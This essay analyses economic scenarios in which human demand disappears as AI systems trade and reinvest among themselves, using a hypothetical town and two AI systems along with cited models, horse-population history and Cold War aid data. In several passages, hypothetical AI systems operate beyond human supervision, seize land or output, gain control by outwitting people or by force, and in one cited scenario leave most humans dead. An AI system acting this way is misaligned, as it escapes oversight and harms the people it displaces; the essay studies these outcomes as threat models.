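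The coral system will look for mistakes only if it gains by exposing them, as it might if the $8 million would otherwise pay for its own services. But if both systems would profit from the repair, perhaps because one would supply the concrete and the other the power, the assistant would have to check for itself whether the dam was safe.

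## How human demand could disappear

An assistant can help the town choose between offers only while the AI systems have a reason to make offers. People often argue that they always will, because producers need buyers and machines don't buy anything. In the best-known version of this argument, Henry Ford II shows the American union leader Walter Reuther round an automated factory and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. *Quote in the News* (O'Toole, 2014) traces the earliest evidence for the story to a union conference in November 1954, where Reuther said he'd had such a conversation, but with an unnamed company official.

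Reuther's reply could mean that carmakers will make sure people can still afford cars, or that only people can buy what factories make, but neither claim has to be true.

### Why sellers may not protect their customers' incomes

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that all know that laid-off workers will stop buying. Suppose ten carmakers pay each worker $100 a day, and a machine could do the same job for $30. Workers spend their whole wage on cars, and those who lose their jobs have no other income.

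Replacing one worker saves a carmaker $70. It also costs the industry $100 in sales, but the ten firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $10. If all ten firms replace a worker, each saves $70 and loses $100. All ten would be better off keeping their workers, but each firm gains by automating, regardless of what the others do.

A monopolist that replaced a worker would lose the full $100 to save $70, so it would keep the worker. With just two firms, each loses only $50 by replacing a worker and still saves $70, so both automate. Competition therefore lowers prices for customers but also gives each firm less reason to care whether customers have money.

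Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would solve the problem. In this example the tax would be $90, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other nine firms. A basic income would give people money to spend but wouldn't change any firm's incentive to automate. Neither policy would work on AI systems that can ignore the government.

In the basic version of the model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem shrinks if the owners do buy those goods. It would also shrink if the firms could sell to machines.

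### Machines as buyers

Machines already use a lot of what the economy produces, including electricity, chips, spare parts and buildings. Economists count most spending on new machines and buildings as investment, and usually expect it to pay off through later sales to people.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use a fairly standard model to show how far investment can replace consumer spending. Automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to owners, who save much of theirs. If the central bank does nothing, sales fall, firms invest less and output drops. If it keeps everyone employed, firms invest heavily in automation and output booms. Workers eventually consume more too, because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. But weak consumer demand can later push interest rates to zero, where the central bank can't easily cut them further,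 and the economy may slump.

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025) argues that investment booms end when they stop earning a return, and that human consumption has mattered because people used new products to create further growth. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive by moving people around. If AI systems do the inventing, better chips can help them design even better chips, and the returns may continue without human buyers.

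Machines can also be cheap to add. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But this assumes the robot's work is worth a human wage. Once robots are plentiful, an hour of their work may be worth much less than $30, which would lengthen the payback.

The factoring system can keep investing without ever making a final sale to anyone. Suppose it has 1,000 machines that mine, refine, build and repair. In a year 100 of them wear out and the rest build 400 more, so it starts the next year with 1,300. It can trade spare chips to the coral system for concrete. Whatever the machines produce beyond their own upkeep goes into factoring, so the system is the final consumer of its own output, as a person is when driving a car.

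Korinek's framework treats people and machines alike, whereas standard economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects that firms invest in. His framework can also describe an economy without people. If the number of humans is zero, their labour and spending vanish from his equations, but the market still clears as long as the machines produce enough to maintain themselves. He concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible.

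Korinek doesn't conclude that human demand will inevitably disappear. In his framework, unproductive machines compete with people for resources, while more productive ones can support a larger human population. The outcome depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain control through the market by starting with property, producing more or saving more patiently. They could also gain it outside the market by outwitting people or using force. His example of taking resources outside the market is the computer virus, which uses computing power that nobody agreed to give it.

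Human buyers could also become unimportant without spending any less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts American consumer spending at about 70 percent of GDP. If human spending stayed at 70 out of an initial total of 100 while all other spending grew by 30 percent a year, the human share would shrink every year.

| Year | Human spending | Other spending | Human share |
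|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 70 | 111 | 39% |
| 10 | 70 | 414 | 14% |
| 20 | 70 | 5,702 | 1.2% |

Sellers that lost every human customer would lose 70 percent of their sales in year 0, but only 1.2 percent in year 20. If human spending grew by 3 percent a year, the loss in year 20 would be 2.2 percent. Non-human demand might not grow by 30 percent a year for that long, since land and energy are limited, but slower growth would reduce the human share of sales to the same level later.

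*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* suggests watching for a falling share of household consumption, rising profits from sales between companies, and high unemployment with low inflation despite strong GDP growth. Inflation may be a misleading sign, however. Fornaro and Wolf expect automation to raise inflation at first if the central bank protects jobs, because wages then have to fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut wages directly, so prices rise instead.

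### Machines that make more machines

The factoring system builds machines because it wants them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows that machines could also crowd out human consumption in a competitive market where nobody wants this.

In the model, people own the firms and the electricity, and each firm decides how much electricity to give its machine. The machine's software determines how many times the machine copies itself before making goods for people. Machines last for one period, so an efficient machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself.

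Suppose the electricity supply is fixed and each of H machines produces 400/(100 + H) units of output, where a unit can be a new machine or goods for people. With 100 machines, each produces two units, one to replace itself and one for people, so people get 100 units. With 300 machines, each produces only the one unit needed to replace itself, so people get nothing.

Now suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself. If buyers can't tell it from the others, it gets the same amount of power and its descendants multiply by 1.1 each generation. Starting as one machine in 1,000, the faulty kind outnumbers the efficient kind after 73 generations. By then, people get about 53 units instead of 100, and the number of machines keeps rising towards 300. A firm with a faulty machine has no reason to stop it if a new machine sells for as much as the goods it displaces.

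The result depends on transparency. If buyers can read every machine's software perfectly, machines that make too many copies of themselves can have a price of zero. Firms then lose money by powering them, so these machines die out. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient market can withstand such errors under perfect transparency. With any less transparency, the only stable equilibrium is one where machines make only more machines and humans consume nothing. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a stark failure of the theorem that competitive markets use resources efficiently.

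Even very good inspection would not stop every fault from spreading. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and larger errors are steadily rarer. They scrap all the copies whenever the measurement proves that the machine was faulty. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets caught 12.5 percent of the time, so the number of its kind is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92 each generation and shrinks. One that makes 1.01 copies gets caught only 0.5 percent of the time, so the number of its kind is multiplied by 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 and grows. Making the fault five times smaller makes it 25 times less likely to be caught, so some faults are always small enough to spread.

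But better inspection greatly slows the spread. In this example, the fastest-growing kind doubles in about 140 generations if the largest error is 0.1, and in about 14,000 if it is 0.01. Those 14,000 generations take 14,000 years if machines copy themselves once a year, but less than two years if they do it every hour.

The proof also assumes that errors close to the maximum are extremely rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 percent chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and the number of such machines would shrink. So the theorem doesn't cover every kind of imperfect inspection.

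*The Selfish Machine* objects more generally to comparing markets with natural selection. People choose which AI systems to keep and can favour obedient ones, as breeders favour docile animals, so even fierce competition does not have to produce selfish machines. This is a good reply where people can see the trait they are selecting for and can change the software. Nobody in Ely and Szentes' model can do this. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous, and the two systems near the town are already beyond human supervision.

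### When buying from a stronger seller doesn't pay

Human demand for what AI systems sell could also disappear if the money people spend on it never comes back to them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* studies this in a model with a fixed stock of money and agents that always spend the same fractions of what they have.

Take two agents, the town and the factoring system. The town spends a fraction p of its money on the system's services and the rest at home. The system spends a fraction q of its money in the town. In the long run, the money flowing each way must be equal, so the town holds a share q/(p + q) of all the money. If a dollar spent at home gives the town a units of utility and a dollar spent on the system gives it b, the town's long-run utility per period is

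q × [pb + (1 − p)a]/(p + q).

This rises with p only if q is greater than a/(b − a). Since q can't be more than 1, the town can gain by buying from the system only if b is at least 2a. The same holds for the system, so they trade in equilibrium only if each at least doubles the utility it gets per dollar by buying from the other.

To see why, suppose a is 1 and the system spends all its money in the town. If the town buys nothing from the system, it ends up with all the money and gets 1 unit of utility. If the town spends everything on the system, it holds only half the money, and its utility falls to 0.75 if b is 1.5 but rises to 1.5 if b is 3.

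If each side gets 1 unit per dollar when it buys from itself and 3 when it buys from the other, there are three equilibria. Both sides can spend all their money on each other and get 1.5 units each, spend half and get 1 each, or spend none and get 0.5 each if they started with equal amounts of money. The second equilibrium is fragile, because if either side spends slightly more or less than half, the other does best by spending everything or nothing.

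The paper then considers two powerful AI agents and two humans. It assumes that a dollar spent on either AI agent always buys more utility than a dollar spent on either human, whoever is spending it. The AI agents therefore buy nothing from the humans. Any money the humans spent on the AI agents would never come back to them, so in every equilibrium the humans trade only with each other.

That assumption is about prices as well as ability. If nobody bought the humans' goods, the price would normally fall until they offered as much value per dollar as other goods. The model fixes utility per dollar, so sellers can't win customers by cutting prices, which is the main way competition helps buyers. The model also uses only the long-run average, leaving out how soon agents want things, so someone who spent her savings on a cure for a fatal disease would count as having made a mistake.

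The model also treats the whole town as one agent. A single household gets hardly any of its money back whether it buys from a neighbour or from the factoring system, so it will usually choose the better service. The town would then steadily lose money. If the townspeople hold $100 million and each year spend 20 percent of what remains on the AI systems, with nothing coming back, they have about $11 million left after ten years. A rule that made everyone buy locally could keep the money in the town, but people would have to give up the better services.

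### Losing wages

Most people can buy things because they work. Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

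Human demand could disappear without any AI system intending it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them with AI. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power, and employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for people but not for software. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

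Growth could make up for part of the loss. If labour's share of income fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, total wages would stay the same in an economy six times as large. If the share fell to zero, no amount of growth would help. Rising wages wouldn't prove that people were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection in which wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

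### Owning the machines

People who own machines, land or shares would still have an income without wages. In the past, the gains from adding capital were limited because capital needed workers. A factory owner with more hammers than workers gained little from another hammer, and each worker became more valuable. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if robots can do all the work, owners can keep reinvesting without that limit. They expect the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up owning almost everything.

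Owners' saving rates then matter a great deal. Suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth and AI systems own the other 10 percent. Wealth earns 30 percent a year, and the AI systems reinvest everything they earn. The table shows the result after 20 years, with total wealth starting at 100.

| Share of their wealth that people spend each year | Human spending, first year | Human spending after 20 years | Human share of all wealth after 20 years |
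|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 390 | 80% |
| 15% | 13.5 | 221 | 44% |
| 30% | 27 | 27 | 4.5% |

Owners who spend 5 percent of their wealth remain very large customers. This is the best objection to the earlier table, which assumed that human spending would never grow. But most people own little and couldn't live on 5 percent of it. Even for owners who can, the ratio of their wealth to that of AI systems that spend nothing on people halves about every 18 years.

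Returns might also be much lower. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, separates several questions in their argument, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. If machines earn 30 percent a year but lose 20 percent of their value each year, their owner gets only 10 percent richer annually, even if they spend nothing.

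Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, doubts that human owners would remain. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting their earnings, so one that pays dividends to households grows more slowly than one that pays none. In the table's terms, a company that pays out 5 percent of its value grows by 25 percent a year, while a rival with no human owners grows by 30 percent. Pueyo expects competition to favour companies without human owners until the only demand left is companies' demand for investment.

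Today, shareholders can replace managers who refuse to pay them, and few investors would fund a company that promised them nothing. Pueyo's argument becomes stronger once AI systems have their own resources and don't need investors. *Dos Capital*, another reply to Trammell and Patel, criticizes these debates for often leaving key assumptions unstated. One assumption that matters here is that AI systems will respect human ownership. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* points out that shares have value only while there is a consensus that they do.

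The factoring system and the coral system have no shareholders, so the townspeople can't buy shares in them. They could still own things that machines need and can't make more of, such as land. If land earned a fifth of all income and people kept half the land, they would receive a tenth of all income however many machines there were. But as rents rose with output, the systems would have more to gain by taking the land. If output grew 30 percent a year for 20 years, the factoring system's annual rent would rise from $4 million to about $760 million.

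## What happens to people no longer needed as customers

As the economy grows, people may buy only a tiny share of what it produces, but this need not hurt them. A household that buys one loaf a week pays the same price per loaf as a household that buys ten. In a competitive market, someone who accounts for 1 percent of all spending still gets goods at marginal cost, because a seller gains from any sale above cost, however small. People lose this protection when they can no longer pay what it costs to serve them.

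### When people can pay less

In the town's market for medical consultations, the most anyone would pay is $100, and each consultation costs $20 to supply. If everyone's budget shrinks by the same amount, demand becomes P = A − Q, where A is the most anyone can pay. Two Bertrand sellers still charge $20, so they sell A − 20 consultations and consumer surplus is (A − 20)²/2.

| Most that anyone can pay | Consultations sold at cost | Surplus, two Bertrand sellers | Surplus, two Cournot sellers | Surplus, monopoly |
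|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 80 | $3,200 | $1,422 | $800 |
| $60 | 40 | $800 | $356 | $200 |
| $30 | 10 | $50 | $22 | $12.50 |
| $20 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the limit falls from $100 to $60, consumer surplus under Bertrand competition falls by three-quarters, because there are half as many buyers and each gains less on average. At a limit of $20, the number of sellers doesn't matter, because competition can remove a seller's markup but can't make anyone sell below cost. If the keenest buyer had only $15, somebody would have to give the town at least $5 for each consultation.

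The table doesn't include the town's share of the whole economy. Even if the coral system bought a million times as much computing power as the townspeople, those townspeople who could pay $60 would still get their 40 consultations, as long as the cost stayed at $20.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth but lose influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. A town that can still pay $100 but makes up 1 percent of the market is relatively disempowered, and a town that can pay only $20 is absolutely disempowered.

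Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more ways than ever to make and share their art but little influence in the states around them. Competition between sellers could keep relatively disempowered people comfortable, but it would help them much less if their small part in the economy eventually left them unable to buy what they need.

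### How small customers lose their suppliers

The cost of serving people can rise even if their incomes don't fall. If AI systems bid up the price of electricity and chips until a consultation costs $60 to supply, a town that can still pay up to $100 for one buys 40 consultations and gains $800. Its gain would fall to the same $800 if the most it could pay dropped to $60 while the cost stayed at $20.

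Food could follow the same pattern. A hectare of farmland might feed five people who each pay $600 a year, leaving the farmer $2,000 after $1,000 in costs. If the factoring system offers $10,000 a year to cover the hectare with solar panels, the farmer earns more by accepting unless the five people each pay $2,200 a year. A town that owns its farmland can refuse the rent and eat the crops, but a household that owns no land has to match the factoring system's offer.

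In a scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, solar panels replace farms as agriculture becomes less profitable than infrastructure for machines in one region after another. Pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. Most of the remaining humans die within a few years of the world abandoning farming, although nobody set out to kill them. Critch and Tsimerman don't give the scenario a probability, but its mechanism requires only that machines can pay more for land than hungry people can.

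Kulveit and colleagues expect that thinking could be cheap in such an economy, so people might have plenty of entertainment and even new drugs while struggling to afford housing or food.

Fixed costs are another danger. Suppose that keeping the medical software up to date costs $1,000 a day, however many people use it. A monopolist charging everyone the same price makes (A − 20)²/4 a day before paying that cost, where A is the most the keenest buyer can pay, so it stays in business only if A is at least $83. If A is between about $65 and $83, the town could keep the service by paying a subscription on top of $20 per consultation. Below $65, the $1,000 is more than all the townspeople together gain from the service. If A is $60, nobody supplies the service, even though some patients would pay up to three times what their consultations cost.

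The number of customers therefore matters when there are fixed costs to share. Ten such towns using the same software would bring a monopolist $4,000 a day even with a limit of $60, enough to cover the $1,000. As customers disappear, those who remain must each pay more or lose the service. Kulveit and colleagues expect supply chains for human goods to fail unevenly, with prices rising first and some necessities later becoming unavailable.

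People could also lose the laws that make AI systems pay them. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by AI profits and guarded by machines would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to citizens because they don't need their taxes.

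A tax on AI systems could give every household enough money to remain a customer. But a government that cut this income would save the full amount, because it would lose no tax revenue, whereas a government that closes schools today can expect its future workers to earn less and pay less tax. Redistribution also gives the government power over households that have no other income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as making the state, rather than the economy, carry the burden of protecting people. Governments may still look after their citizens out of conviction or habit, but they would lose one strong reason to do so.

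### Worse treatment before the end

An AI ruler may start treating people worse while it still needs them. With the earlier figures for the town's silicon, a ruler skims part of the output instead of taking everything only if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.75. Let h be the chance each year that human patronage becomes worthless, perhaps because machines learn to refine silicon more cheaply. The ruler gets next year's gain only if this hasn't happened, so its effective discount factor is δ × (1 − h), and it takes everything if this falls below 0.75.

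If δ is 0.9 and h is 0.2, the effective factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The ruler takes everything this year, even though there is an 80 percent chance it will still want the town's silicon next year. The town loses just as much if the ruler believes in a breakthrough that never comes.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, but how long people remain useful also matters. At a discount factor of 0.9, the ruler holds back from taking everything if h, the yearly chance that people stop being useful, is below about 17 percent. The limit rises to 24 percent at a discount factor of 0.99 and cannot exceed 25 percent, however patient the ruler is. A ruler that expects to need people for less than four years on average will therefore take everything, even if it values the distant future as much as today.

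Suppliers would respond in the same way. The coral system had kept the town's clinic open because $1 million a year in future business was worth more to it than a one-time gain of $3 million from closing it. With an effective discount factor of 0.72, that business is worth only 0.72/0.28 × $1 million, or about $2.6 million, so the coral system closes the clinic. But two sellers need a factor of only 0.5 to keep their prices high together, so the same risk can end a supplier's good behaviour towards the town without breaking up a cartel that overcharges it.

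A known end date is worse. Suppose everyone knows that machines will replace the town's silicon refiners after ten years. In the tenth year the ruler has no future output to protect, so it will take everything. People who foresee this will leave at the end of the ninth year. But then the ruler has nothing to gain by holding back in the ninth year either, so people will want to leave after the eighth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the ruler takes everything immediately. Economists call this a last-period problem.

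If there were instead a 10 percent chance each year that machines would replace the refiners, people would also remain useful for ten years on average. But the ruler's effective discount factor would be 0.81 and it would skim, so people are safer in this model when nobody knows when the machines will replace them.

The reasoning about a known date fails if people who can't leave keep producing anyway, or if either side doubts that the other has worked through all ten steps. AI systems are probably less likely than people to stop partway. An AI system working on a replacement for human labour would also know more about the date than the townspeople, so it could prepare while they still expected many more years of trade.

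### Horses after the engine

Writers who worry that people will become unnecessary often compare them to horses. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who reports that American farms had 26.5 million horses and other equines in 1915 and 700,000 a century later.

Earlier inventions had not reduced the need for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that a horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses held up because people shipped far more goods. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses were also needed to carry goods to and from stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

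Engines eventually took over nearly all the work horses did. The essay uses an example to explain why comparative advantage didn't save horses. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. The farmer should keep the horse only if that extra hauling is worth more than the horse's upkeep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses still cost more to keep than their work was worth. In reply to a comment, the author suggested that tractors had made hay cheaper but not stables, vets or the farmer's time.

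The number of horses and mules on American farms fell slowly at first and then faster. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports almost 26 million in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The number fell by 44 percent in the first 20 years, 46 percent in the next ten and 57 percent in the last eight.

At first, much of the fall in horse numbers came from lower births. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from the 1920s, reports that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918, and that 11 percent of farm horses were under four years old. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6 percent as many horses and mules as farms lost that year. By 1956 the figure was 49 percent, according to Csorba. The essay on horse employment notes that many farmers kept their old horses after buying machines, partly out of affection.

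The example of horses shows that workers who have long adapted to new machines may still be unable to adapt to one that does everything they do. But horses were never customers. They couldn't own a field, vote or refuse an offer, and their owners decided whether they would breed. The comparison is therefore much more useful for thinking about people who live only on wages than about people who own land or can still enforce their rights.

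### Countries courted during the Cold War

Countries that the United States and the Soviet Union courted were more like customers, because they could offer their loyalty to either side. Mkandawire (2010) argues that African governments could no longer play one donor off against another when the Cold War ended. Falling export prices, debt and the loss of private loans had also weakened them. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reports that foreign aid worldwide, adjusted for inflation, fell by 21 percent between 1992 and 1997.

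Boschini and Olofsgård (2005), in *Foreign Aid*, tested whether the end of the Cold War rivalry caused the fall in aid. They compared the aid budgets of 17 Western donors from 1970 to 1997 with military spending by the Soviet Union and its allies, and by Russia after 1990. In the 1970s and 1980s, a 10 percent rise in that spending went with roughly 4 to 6 percent more aid, but the link disappeared in the 1990s. After accounting for the donors' incomes, unemployment and budget deficits, as well as new aid to eastern Europe, they concluded that donors had lost an important motive for giving.

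Not every donor followed this pattern. Aid from Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden showed no clear link to Soviet military spending even during the Cold War. Countries that received American military aid also got more development aid than similar countries in the 1970s and 1980s, but not in the early 1990s. But French aid favoured those countries even more after the Cold War.

One analysis of American aid to Africa seems to contradict the idea that countries lose out when rivals stop courting them. *The Surprise Party* (Goldstein and Moss, 2003) examined this aid from 1961 to 2000. In an analysis that accounted for which parties controlled the presidency and Congress, aid was about $388 million a year higher after the Cold War. When the analysis accounted only for the president's party, the end of the Cold War made no clear difference.

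The $388 million figure is hard to interpret. The analysis also found that aid was $725 million lower when a Democratic president faced a Republican Congress than when Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress. In these data, that combination occurred only from 1995 to 2000, so the analysis can't separate the effect of Congress on the later cuts from that of the end of the Cold War. Together, the two figures put aid in those years $337 million below what an all-Democratic government would have given during the Cold War, leaving aside the long-term upward trend.

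Goldstein and Moss also show that aid recipients can have supporters for reasons unrelated to rivalry. African-American groups, humanitarian organisations, businesses and evangelical Christians all pressed for aid to Africa. Such support could help people no longer needed as customers, but only if they have allies with influence over the donor.

Cold War rivalry didn't always help ordinary people in the countries that received aid. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that while donors needed a government as an ally, they couldn't credibly threaten to cut off its aid for refusing democratic reforms. After the Cold War they could, and their conditions became more effective. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) similarly finds that, on average, aid was linked to a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War, though dictators of particular strategic importance could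 still use aid to resist change afterwards. If AI systems compete for a town's business, its councillors may likewise gain more than its residents, some of whom may be better off when the competition ends.

Aid can also fall for other reasons. According to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, aid from its main donor group fell by 23.1 percent after inflation in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. That one-year drop was larger than the fall between 1992 and 1997.

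The Cold War comparison is probably too hopeful in one respect. Countries that lost aid still had farms, workers and their own governments, and the donors' economies could keep growing without the recipients' land. People whom AI systems no longer needed as customers might have to compete with those systems for electricity and food.

### What could outlast demand

Ownership can support people who have no other income. A town that owns the land under the factoring system's computers can collect rent even if nobody wants its residents' labour, as long as someone enforces its title. Hanson hoped that AI systems would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. But a legal system can protect powerful parties from one another and still give everyone else weaker rights, as *Johnson v. M'Intosh* did with Native nations.

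People's property titles would be safer if AI systems' rights depended on them. If the coral system leases its site from the town and the factoring system claims the same land, the coral system has a reason to defend the town's title. It loses that reason if the two systems agree to divide the land.

Revocable permissions can keep their value after people stop buying anything. If the town's engineers control the power supply to the factoring system's computers, the most the system will pay for permission to use it depends on what its own power station would cost. The town can make the arrangement last longer by charging less than this maximum, since a high price encourages the system to look for an alternative. The permission becomes worthless once the system has its own power station or can take control of the town's supply.

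People could also use their bargaining power early to obtain commitments. A ruler may limit what it takes so that people will produce more, as Thompson suggests, but it loses this motive once it no longer needs their output. A promise based on that motive would then last only if something else enforced it.

The town could ask for durable goods now instead of depending on promises. At a discount factor of 0.9, $3 million a year for water, starting now, is worth $30 million. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the buyer will stop needing the water, the payments are worth only 3/(1 − 0.72), or about $10.7 million. The council might do well to accept $12 million worth of wells, solar panels and medical equipment in exchange for a permanent right to the water. A buyer that puts the yearly chance at 10 percent would value that right at about $15.8 million and could agree. A buyer that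 insists on paying yearly instead may expect to stop needing the water soon. The equipment would raise the town's outside option if the townspeople could maintain it and nobody took it from them.

AI systems that care about humans could protect people who have nothing left to offer. The donors whose aid didn't track Soviet military spending and the farmers who kept their old horses are modest precedents. Such AI systems would also have to be strong enough to stop their rivals from taking what people need.

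The form of the system's concern for people also matters. Suppose leaving the town alone costs the coral system $2 million a year in lost reef-building, while clearing the land would cost the townspeople the $70 million a year they live on. If the system counts each dollar they lose as a 10-cent loss to itself, it will value their loss at $7 million, which is more than the $2 million it would gain, and leave them alone. But if the land's value for reef-building grows by 30 percent a year, it will exceed $7 million within five years, and the system will clear the town.

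By contrast, a coral system that always reserved 1 percent of its resources for people could spare the town indefinitely, as long as its resources grew as fast as the land's value. If it started with $1 billion a year, the $2 million cost would be 0.2 percent of its resources.
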